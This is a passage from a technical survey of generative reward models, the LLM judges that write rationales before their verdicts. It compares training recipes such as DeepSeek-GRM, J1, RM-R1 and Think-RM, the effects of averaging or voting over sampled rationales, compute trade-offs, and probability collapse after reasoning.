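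Hindsight may also do harm because a writer who knows that answer A won can start from that conclusion and collect points in its favour. The trained judge isn't told which answer won, so it may learn to pick a winner on a quick impression and then argue for it. Impressions formed on UltraFeedback would work on more UltraFeedback data but fail elsewhere, which is the pattern Mahan and colleagues found. The reference solutions that Zhang and colleagues gave their rationale writer carry less of this risk, because a judge can work out a solution for itself.

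### Reinforcement learning and DeepSeek-GRM

Reinforcement learning avoids both problems. The judge is the policy, and it writes several judgements of the same answers. A program compares each verdict with the label, and GRPO makes the text of the correct judgements more probable. The judge writes all the rationales itself, without seeing the label. Because GRPO standardises the rewards, 1 and 0 have the same effect as +1 and −1.

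In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 27B this way at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, reads a question with one or more answers. It first writes principles, which are criteria suited to that question, then critiques each answer and rates it from 1 to 10. They call the method pointwise because each answer gets its own rating, although the judge reads all the answers together.

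The principles came out of a preliminary test on RewardBench's hard chat questions. Gemma got 59.1% right without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. The filter kept principles that had led GPT-4o to rank the same test answers correctly, so the 68.0% figure is inflated. GPT-4o got 76.1% right without principles, 75.9% with its own unfiltered ones, and 77.8% with the filtered ones. Good principles evidently help more than just any principles, so Liu and colleagues wanted to train the judge to write good ones.

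Training begins with a cold start, in which the model learns the format by imitation. An existing judge writes several judgements for each question. Liu and colleagues discard those that rank the wrong answer first, and drop the question if every judgement is right, because it is too easy. Because sampling rarely produces a correct judgement on some hard questions, they also sample one judgement per question with the best answer named in the prompt. These hinted judgements sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.

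Reinforcement learning follows. If answer j is the best according to the label and S_i is the rating of answer i, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \ne j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a single answer, the rating has to equal the label. For several answers, the best one has to be rated above all the others. If the second of three answers is the best, ratings of 6, 8 and 5 earn +1, while ratings of 8, 8 and 5 earn −1 because of the tie. Ratings of 1, 10 and 1 also earn +1, so the reward does not train the judge on how far apart its ratings should be. Liu and colleagues gave no reward for following the format and used a larger Kullback-Leibler penalty to preserve it.

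The table shows how each part of the training affects the judge's average accuracy, in percent, over four sets of preference questions. The judge always generated the most probable next token.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1 |
| With the cold start | 68.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 68.7 |
| With both (DeepSeek-GRM) | 69.9 |
| With both, but without writing principles | 67.5 |

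Reinforcement learning without the cold start added 2.6 points, and Liu and colleagues stress its importance. But the cold start alone added 2.7 points and used fewer resources. Leaving out the hinted judgements lowered the cold start's result to 68.0%, while leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4%, which fits the observation about skipped analysis. The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on how judgements are sampled. With a single judgement sampled at a temperature of 0.5, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% and the version with only the cold start averaged 67.8%. The gap widened again when the judge combined several samples.

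Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model from Gemma 2 27B on the compatible part of the same data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE contains people's preferences, and another, PPE Correctness, tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers in maths, science, programming and instruction-following. RMB is another preference benchmark.

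| Model (all from Gemma 2 27B) | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the best average, but its lead comes from RewardBench and RMB. On PPE Correctness, where one would expect reasoning to help most, it scored 6.9 points below the Bradley-Terry model and only 1 point above the prompted judge. The judge can write sensible criteria and a fluent critique without solving the problem, which isn't enough to judge answers to a hard maths question. Liu and colleagues doubted that longer reasoning would fix this, because DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did worse on 300 RewardBench questions than a cold-started judge with 236 billion parameters.

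### Four recipes from May 2025

Within weeks, four groups had published judges that reason for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models at Meta for *J1*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) mainly used Alibaba's Qwen models for *RM-R1*. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges called RRMs, built on Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B for *Think-RM*. The main version of each judge reads two answers, writes which is better, and learns through GRPO.

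| Judge | Rationales imitated before reinforcement learning | Reward for a right or wrong verdict | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 70B | None | 1 or 0 | 93.3 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 8,700 by o3 and Claude, which knew the label | +1 or −1 | 91.4 |
| RRM, 32B | None about judging | +1 or −1 | 91.2 |
| Think-RM, 8B | 6,000 by QwQ-32B, which did not know the label | 1 or 0 | 86.4 |

None of these reasoning judges beat the best discriminative models on RewardBench, where INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1%. Reasoning is more of an advantage on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small errors and avoid favouring an answer for its style. RM-R1 scored 79.1% and J1 82.7%, compared with 70.9% for INF-ORM.

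J1 and RRM also avoid DeepSeek-GRM's weakness on verifiable problems. On the parts of PPE Correctness that cover maths, graduate-level science and general knowledge, DeepSeek-GRM averages 63.1% and the Bradley-Terry model it was compared with averages 66.3%, while J1 averages 77.0% and RRM 80.7%. Some of the gap comes from different starting models, since the Llama model behind J1 scored 68.8% before any training as a judge. In Best-of-N on the MATH competition problems, with 32 solutions per problem, RRM chose a correct solution 89.8% of the time and a discriminative Skywork model did so 56.3% of the time. RRM chose by knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons instead of the 496 needed to compare every pair.

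Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 without human labels. For 17,000 requests from real chats, they had a language model distort the request and answer the distorted version, which almost certainly gives a worse answer to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer in each pair is a solution with a wrong result. These pairs teach the judge to detect mistakes more than to predict people's preferences. Training raised the 70B model's score from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on PPE Preference.

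An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs with two rounds of DPO, so comparing it with J1 isolates the training method fairly well. On PPE overall, J1 led by 5.7 points at 8B (59.8% against 54.1%) and by 1.7 at 70B (69.6% against 67.9%). On RewardBench, the 70B EvalPlanner led by half a point. Reinforcement learning seems to work better than DPO, but by less for stronger models.

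Whitehouse and colleagues also tried giving wrong verdicts a negative reward and concluded that it makes the judge slightly worse. In standard GRPO, this change should have almost no effect as long as every judgement contains a readable verdict. Yet accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on a benchmark of 205 pairs and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another of 350 pairs. The most likely explanation is that two training runs can differ this much by chance, so small gains in the literature on judges deserve suspicion.

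### One answer or two

A variant of J1 reads one answer at a time and writes a score from 0 to 10. It trains on the same pairs, scoring each answer separately and earning a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. Scoring answers separately removes position bias, which remained a serious problem for the pairwise version. On PPE Correctness, swapping the answers changed the 8B pairwise judge's verdict in 36.8% of cases. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 28.7%.

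Pointwise judging is nearly as accurate as pairwise judging, and it gives every answer its own score. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the pointwise judge was right 53.8% of the time, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders 39.1% of the time. These figures overstate the difference, because random guessing would be right on nearly 50% of pairs by the first measure and 25% by the second. The pointwise judge also gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right raises its accuracy to 58.5%, compared with 59.2% or 58.4% for the pairwise judge in a single order. At 70B, the same calculation gives 71.9% for the pointwise judge and 72.9% or 72.3% for the pairwise one.

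### Reasoning against direct verdicts

Comparing a reasoning judge with a direct judge trained on the same data gives better evidence that the reasoning itself helps. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes this comparison at two model sizes. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
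| RRM, 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| Direct, 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM, 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Writing a rationale made the 7B judge 10.5 points better at judging maths and code, and the 32B judge 7.4 points better. The effects on other categories were mixed. The 7B judge lost 4.8 points on safety, and the 32B judge lost 4.0 on hard chat. The gains on maths and code may be somewhat inflated, as with GenPRM, because the starting models had already learned to reason at length.

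RM-R1 started from an ordinary Qwen model, so its comparison avoids that objection. Over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the reasoning judge averaged 81.2%, and a direct judge trained on all the same comparisons averaged 77.4%. The reasoning judge led by 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. It had also learned from rationales written by o3 and Claude, so Chen and colleagues trained another direct judge on the same rationales and then on verdicts alone. That judge averaged 77.8%, so most of the advantage seems to depend on writing the rationale when judging.

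### What the judge learns before reinforcement learning

RM-R1 has an explicit procedure for judging. The prompt tells the model to decide first whether the task is reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and then compares the two answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria, justifies the weights and applies them. Chen and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured RewardBench accuracy:

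| Version of the 32B judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 90.1 |
| With the decision between reasoning and chat | 90.8 |
| With imitation of o3 and Claude first (RM-R1) | 91.4 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, though it provides 3.7 of the 5.6 points. Imitation adds only 0.6 points here, but it made training steadier. In a test with a 14B model, reinforcement learning without imitation became unstable near the end, and the reward dropped sharply.

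Imitation also improved the rubrics. In one example, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A gave a tidy list with some doubtful items, and Chatbot B gave a shorter list with explanations. The judge trained by reinforcement learning alone preferred A for being relevant and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and correctly chose B, partly on the grounds that vision loss is not typical of the disease. Vision loss is, however, a recognised complication.

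Rationales written with hindsight can evidently still train a good judge. RM-R1's teacher models were told which answer had won, as in the hindsight experiment of Mahan and colleagues. Yet with imitation alone, on about 9,000 comparisons, the judge averaged 79.2% over the three benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for a direct judge trained on the same comparisons. The student was four times as large as Mahan's, and the rationales had to solve the problem or set out criteria before comparing the answers. *RationalRewards* (2026), which trains judges of generated images, also anchors its rationales on the known preference. It compares this with plain imitation of the same teacher and credits the anchoring for its gains.

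Think-RM tests more directly which text is worth imitating. Its training data are comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset in which people also wrote their reasons. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length and then writes a short explanation, judged each comparison ten times. Hong and colleagues kept the longest judgement with the right verdict for each comparison. They trained one judge on the long reasoning and others on QwQ's short explanations or on people's reasons. All the judges in the table started from Llama 3.1 8B and learned from the same 6,000 comparisons.

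| Training | HelpSteer2, held out | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.6 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| People's written reasons | 81.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| QwQ's short explanations | 76.1 | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| QwQ's long reasoning | 74.9 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Long reasoning, then reinforcement learning (Think-RM) | 81.5 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

The long reasoning and the short explanations come from the same teacher, so both are off-policy for Llama. Only the long reasoning transferred to the harder benchmarks, with gains of 7 to 8 points over the short explanations. QwQ writes its explanation after reaching a verdict, whereas the long reasoning includes the doubts, checks and changes of direction that led to it. A judge probably learns more from this process than from a justification written afterwards. But length itself may matter, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.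 Choosing the longest correct judgement also gave better results than choosing the shortest on every benchmark.

Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on familiar data by 6.7 points, but added only 0.9 points on RewardBench and nothing on RM-Bench. It also cut the average judgement on RM-Bench from 3,229 tokens to 1,799. In this recipe, the judge's ability to handle unfamiliar problems came almost entirely from imitation, and reinforcement learning made the judge more concise and better adapted to its annotators.

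A second version of Think-RM writes a number from −3 to 3 to show which response it prefers and how strongly. The reward is 1 for the exact number and 0.5 if only the direction is right. Unlike DeepSeek-GRM's reward, this one also trains the judge to get the strength of the preference right. This version scored 84.5% on RewardBench and 72.4% on RM-Bench after training on only 4,000 comparisons.

### Rewards for more than the verdict

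Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts also reinforces lucky guesses, so several methods from 2026 reward the reasoning as well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that judges comparing two answers often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique, whereas in maths a right answer rarely comes from invalid reasoning. Its method rewards critiques that resemble those written by people.

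*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives this idea a precise form. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)}{|R_h|}$$

R_outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. |R_h| is the number of reasons that people gave, 𝕀(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P@k is the share of matches among the judge's first k reasons. Suppose people gave three reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The sum is 1 + 2/3, and dividing it by 3 gives 0.56. The reward is 0.56 if the judge chose the right answer and 0 if it chose the wrong one. Putting the matching reasons first and second would raise the reward for a right answer to 0.67, so placing weak points ahead of matching reasons lowers the reward.

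The drawback of using human reasons is that someone has to write them. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses the older sequence of fine-tuning and DPO, but chooses its training pairs by a score that combines the verdict with the quality of the justification. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes self-training guided by the consistency of the judge's own output. This costs little, but it can reinforce errors that the judge makes consistently.

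DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles with all the answers in view. A judge that is given one answer at a time can't do this, and it might write different criteria for each answer, which would make its scores impossible to compare. *CE-RM* (2026) solves this with a 4B judge that writes criteria from the question alone and then applies the same criteria to every answer. The judge learns both steps by reinforcement learning from pairwise labels. Its reported advantage is largest in Best-of-N, where consistent scores matter most.

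Other developers have adapted the recipe to narrower tasks. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), the judge reads everything an agent did and writes its reasoning, a short critique and a score. It learns from 28,000 examples by imitation and 90,000 by reinforcement learning. The judge in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares two responses by an AI agent that handles personal information. It writes one line of reasoning, marks whether each response leaks anything, and gives a preference from −2 to +2. Reinforcement learning trains it to match human annotations of both leaks and preference.

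### Written scores and token probabilities

In most of these recipes, a program reads the score from the judge's written text instead of using a token probability. RM-R1, RRM and the pairwise J1 write the name of the better answer, while DeepSeek-GRM, the pointwise J1 and the judges for agents and privacy write a number. Written verdicts suit reinforcement learning because the program can compare them directly with labels. The token probability is also less useful after a long rationale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *RRC* that it often collapses. But written scores can tie. The pointwise J1 gave some pairs equal scores even though it can give fractional scores.

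Some recent judges write a rationale and also use the probability-weighted mean of ratings, as in *G-Eval*. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026), the judge writes a whole number, but the reward is the mean of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities at that position. If 3 has a probability of 0.4 and 4 has 0.6, the judge will usually write 4, but the reward is 3.6.

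*DramaChain Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI-generated short dramas, also uses this mean in training the judge. If ŝ is the mean on a scale from 1 to 5 and s* is the average human score, the main part of the reward for each criterion is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\,|\hat{s} - s^*|$$

With ŝ = 3.6 and a human score of 3.2, the judge receives a reward of 0.90, whereas a written score of 4 would receive 0.80. The judge can also receive smaller rewards for following the format and identifying the right defects. The score-based reward trains the judge to match the size of human scores as well as the order of the answers, but it requires human ratings, which are harder to collect than comparisons.

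Two other designs change either the rationale or how the score is computed from it. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a language model writes rubrics, evaluations and a score for each answer. A second model with a scoring layer then reads this text and computes its own score from the hidden state just before each written number. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses the rationale into a short series of weighted mixtures of tokens, which no one can read as ordinary sentences. The judge then writes which answer it prefers.

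## Averaging over many rationales, and what it costs

A reasoning GenRM can score the same answer differently from one run to the next, because one rationale may catch an error that another misses. Developers get a steadier score by sampling several rationales and averaging the results, but each extra rationale uses more tokens.

### The average as an estimate

The judge's overall belief that an answer is correct takes in every rationale it could write, each weighted by its probability:

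$$\bar{p}(\text{Yes} \mid x, y) = \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y)\; p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v)\right]$$

The sum has far too many terms to compute, but a sample mean estimates it. Zhang and colleagues draw K rationales and use

$$r_K(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(i)})$$

The mean needs no further weights, because the judge already writes likely rationales more often.

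Suppose an answer is correct and four rationales give "Yes" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The mean is 0.74, which favours the answer. If these four are typical, a judge that wrote only one rationale would be wrong a quarter of the time. The standard error of the mean over K rationales is roughly √(0.75 × 0.25/K), or 0.22 with four rationales and 0.08 with 32.

Noise is especially harmful in Best-of-N, which selects the answer with the highest score. Suppose there are eight wrong answers, and each gets a high score in 10% of rationales. With one rationale per answer, the probability that at least one wrong answer gets a high score is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 32 rationales per answer, the wrong answers' mean scores are about 0.1, far below the correct answer's mean of 0.75.

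Averaging repeated runs of a scoring layer or a direct GenRM doesn't help, because each computes the same number every time. If the model writes a critique before the scoring layer, the score varies between runs, but not necessarily enough for averaging to help. When Liu and colleagues averaged eight scores from such a model, its accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 68.8%, because the score hardly changed even when the critique changed a lot.

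### Probabilities, verdicts and written scores

Zhang and colleagues call their method majority voting, although it averages probabilities. A true vote counts the written verdicts. In the example, three of the four verdicts are "Yes", a share of 0.75, which is close to the mean. The two methods tend to agree because probabilities are usually near 0 or 1 after a rationale. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that counting also works well. The methods can differ when the judge is unsure. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.05 give three votes for "Yes" but a mean of 0.43.

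Liu and colleagues add up the ratings DeepSeek-GRM gives an answer over repeated judgements. Eight judgements give totals between 8 and 80, so an answer can get 73 different scores instead of ten, and ties become rarer. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles for each judgement, and Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers each time to reduce position bias.

A pairwise judge can only vote for one answer or the other, so counting its verdicts ignores the probability it assigned to each. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of including these probabilities, using a pairwise judge trained in the same way as DeepSeek-GRM. It averaged 67.0% with one judgement, 67.6% with a vote over eight, and 68.1% when each vote was weighted by the probability of its verdict token.

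### How much averaging helps

On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues needed only two sampled rationales to beat greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes the most probable next token. This held for all three sizes of judge, and more rationales improved results further. Mahan and colleagues found that voting over 32 rationales added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. For judges trained on UltraInteract, it added 4.6 points on held-out data and 4.9 on RewardBench.

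The gains from voting can shrink as judges improve. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, 16 votes raised RewardBench accuracy by 2.6 points for the 7B judge, but by 0.7 for the 32B judge, which already scored 91.2%.

The table shows DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy, in percent, over four sets of preference questions. In the last column, a second reward model discards the weaker half of the judgements.

| Judgements sampled | All ratings added | Weaker half discarded |
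|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

A single judgement scores 69.9% with greedy decoding. Averaging eight randomly sampled judgements adds 2.7 points over a single randomly sampled one, but only 0.7 over the greedy one. Much of the benefit of averaging here therefore comes from recovering the accuracy lost to random sampling.

The improvement was also uneven. Going from one judgement to 32 raised accuracy by 5.3 points on RMB but by only 0.9 on the verifiable problems of PPE Correctness. Averaging more judgements helps little when the judge can't solve the problem.

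Prompted judges are noisy too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated judgements 50 times per question and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to the judge's inconsistency. Reaching 95% agreement with the consensus took 11 trials. Such agreement shows that the verdict is stable, but the consensus may still be wrong.

### Discarding weak critiques

The second reward model, which Liu and colleagues call a meta RM, has a scoring layer. It learns to predict whether a judgement by DeepSeek-GRM ranked the best answer first. It then scores all the judgements, and only the ratings from the higher-scoring half count. Eight judgements filtered this way did better than 32 unfiltered ones.

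Part of the gain may come from a second opinion on the answers, since predicting whether a ranking is right is also a way of judging them. The results from keeping only one of 32 judgements suggest this. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.2% on PPE Correctness and fell from 69.7% to 65.2% on RMB. Both scores moved toward those of Liu and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model (66.7% and 57.9%). Keeping 16 judgements gave the best average, so combining several opinions still helped.

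### Errors that all rationales share

Averaging over more rationales brings the mean score closer to the judge's expected score, which may be wrong. In the streaming-services problem, a judge that overlooked the word "each" in 95% of its rationales would give the wrong solution a score of about 0.95, however many rationales it wrote.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) gives an example using solutions to simple linear equations. Some solutions take the usual route, while others take a valid detour, such as doubling both sides before collecting terms. Qwen3-14B judged whether every step was valid, first with a single judgement and then by majority vote over seven judgements. On the usual solutions, voting raised accuracy from 86.5% to 99.6%. On solutions with detours, it raised accuracy only from 52.7% to 53.6%, and the model still rejected 82% of the valid ones. Voting removed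 nearly all the random mistakes but left the model's tendency to treat an unfamiliar step as an error.

Another of their results is harder to interpret. When GPT-OSS 20B judged whether the final answers in the detour solutions were correct, voting cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 32.0%. The sampled judgements must have been much less accurate than the deterministic one, perhaps partly because malformed replies counted as errors. Shared errors can't explain a fall this large, because if single samples had been right 76.3% of the time on average, a majority of seven independent samples would have been right at least 70% of the time, whatever the mix of easy and hard cases.

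Voting can nevertheless make a judge less reliable, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact condition. Let T_K be the probability that a majority of K judgements accepts a correct answer, and F_K the probability that it accepts a wrong one. When there are many candidate answers and the system picks at random among the accepted ones, K judgements do worse than one if

$$\frac{F_K}{F_1} > \frac{T_K}{T_1}$$

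Suppose a single judgement accepts any correct answer 90% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 40% are convincing and pass 60% of the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. One judgement therefore accepts 27% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many judgements accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts the convincing 40% of wrong answers. If half the candidates are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 77% to 71%.

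Rounding each answer's votes to a yes or no causes the damage. The mean scores would be 0.9 for correct answers and 0.6 for convincing wrong ones, so choosing the highest mean would still work. Averaging fails when the judge accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges. Real judges met the condition for harm on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

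The eight judges were different models, so adding other judges is only a partial remedy. If the errors of each pair of judges have correlation ρ, then K judges are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-judge panel is equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), mixing models from different families does not make their errors independent if they share a prompt.

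### Counting the tokens

If a solver writes N solutions of T_S tokens each, and a judge writes K rationales of T_V tokens for each solution, the total is

$$N\,T_S + N K\,T_V = N\,T_S\,(1 + \lambda K), \qquad \lambda = T_V / T_S$$

If a solver writes 32 solutions of 500 tokens each, and the reward model writes 32 rationales of 1,000 tokens for each solution, the solutions use 16,000 tokens and the rationales use 1,024,000. With that combined total, the solver could have written 2,080 solutions.

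Singhi and colleagues therefore asked whether a fixed compute budget is better used to generate more solutions or to judge them. They compared reasoning GenRMs with self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer and needs no judge. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved MATH problems, and a fine-tuned copy judged the solutions. With 32 rationales per solution, the judge matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed eight times as much compute when the rationales were included.

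The comparison was repeated with other models and tests. The table gives the compute the GenRM needed, as a multiple of what self-consistency used.

| Solver and judge | Test | To match self-consistency | To beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 128× for a gain of 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 512× for 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× for nearly double the score |
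| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 64× for 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | GPQA | – | 256× for 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× for 2.5% |

Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions on MATH, because further samples mostly confirm which answer is the most common. A judge can still help by picking out a correct answer that few solutions reach, so it helps most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The small gains in the table are uncertain, because the tests used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions. A gain of 3.8% is at most about five problems, and the gain on GPQA is fewer than two questions.

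Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a compute budget C when using a GenRM. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of rationales per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each.

### Cheaper judges

A discriminative model leaves nearly the whole computation budget for generating solutions. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the computation needed to write and judge 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a difficult school competition. Writing them with a 32B model took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Judging each once with Heimdall, a reasoning judge of the same size, took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶, while a 1.5B model with a scoring layer took 4.1 × 10¹⁴. Heimdall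 therefore used about 76 times as many operations as the 1.5B model, though much of the difference comes from the smaller model being one-twentieth the size.

The small model was a poor judge by itself. Choosing the solution it scored highest solved 60.8% of the problems, compared with 66.6% for self-consistency. But adding up its scores for all solutions with the same final answer, and choosing the answer with the highest total, solved 68.8%. Another way of combining scores with vote counts solved 69.1%. Montgomery and colleagues found that such combinations outperformed Heimdall with two rationales per solution up to a budget of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it took to write the 32 solutions. Above that budget, Heimdall started to do better.

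### Later comparisons

In a study that is partly a reply to Singhi and colleagues, Iyengar argues that no fixed division of the budget works everywhere, because the best one depends on the solver, the judge and the problems. The study's method, SPLIT, uses a small set of labelled problems to estimate how often the solver succeeds and how often the judge errs, then predicts the success rate of each possible division. On new problems, it came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule, including one adapted from the exponents above, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

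Other 2026 papers also give little support to using a judge by default. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares step-by-step verification with self-consistency on GPQA, allowing either method to decline to answer. When both used about the same number of output tokens, self-consistency answered 35 of 100 questions and got 29 right, and the data could not show that either method was better. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), letting the solver reason for longer at the start was among the most cost-effective options for maths, ahead of checking its answer later. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which studies questions about videos, recommends first measuring the accuracy of self-consistency on labelled examples. Where self-consistency was already close to the best result observed, no judge improved on it. In some cases, the model used as a judge did better by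 answering the question itself.

Self-consistency works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. Correct proofs or essays rarely match word for word, so there is no majority to find, and the alternative to averaging is a better way of checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, which proposes specific errors in a proof and then checks each one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports the share of invalid proofs each method caught when it could reject at most 5% of valid ones. On the Hard2Verify benchmark, with GPT-OSS-120B, a single judgement caught 54.4%, voting over 16 judgements caught 69.2%, and OSVerify caught 84.7%. OSVerify also did at least as well as voting at every token budget tested, with votes of up to 64 judgements.

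### Longer rationales or more of them

A developer can also use extra tokens for one longer rationale. Averaging cancels errors that vary from one rationale to the next, but a longer rationale can include a calculation that every short one leaves out. The extra length should therefore help most when the judge has to work something out.

The evidence on judges is limited but fits this expectation. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, longer thinking improved judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one long judgement per question, DeepSeek-R1 got 95.6% of RewardBench's reasoning questions right, compared with 86.9% for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 shorter ones. But on safety questions, R1 scored 73.3% and DeepSeek-GRM 90.0%. R1 is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, and its scores come from only 300 questions.

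Studies of models that solve problems disagree about whether one long attempt is better than voting over several shorter ones. *L1* (2025), which trains a model to control the length of its reasoning, found that longer reasoning almost always beat voting with the same number of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite for models prompted to continue after they would have stopped. With 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than one extended attempt. The results probably differ because only L1's model had been trained to use the extra length.

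Writing several rationales is faster than writing one long one. A judge can write eight in parallel with little extra delay, but it has to write a long one token by token.

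## How reasoning sharpens the probability, and ways to keep a graded score

A GenRM's two advantages, a graded score and written reasoning, conflict. Once the judge has concluded in its rationale that the third line of a solution is wrong, the next word is almost certain to be "No". In this effect, called probability collapse, the word's probability reflects the rationale's conclusion and little of the judge's uncertainty about the solution.

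Suppose 70% of a judge's rationales accept an answer and 30% reject it. The probability of "Yes" is 0.99 after an accepting rationale and 0.02 after a rejecting one. Averaged over rationales, the judge's overall probability of "Yes" is 0.70. But a judge that writes only one rationale scores the answer either 0.99 or 0.02. A direct GenRM with the same overall probability would give 0.70 in a single token.

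The uncertainty has moved from the verdict token to the choice of rationale. If p_v is the probability of "Yes" after rationale v, and p̄ is its mean over rationales, then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[p_v(1-p_v)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_v(p_v)$$

The left side is the total variance of a yes/no verdict, 0.2104 in the example. The first term on the right, 0.0128, is the part still visible in the verdict token. The second term, 0.1976, or 94% of the total, depends on which rationale the judge happens to write. Averaging over many rationales recovers this second part, but each rationale takes more tokens to generate.

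### Why the probability collapses

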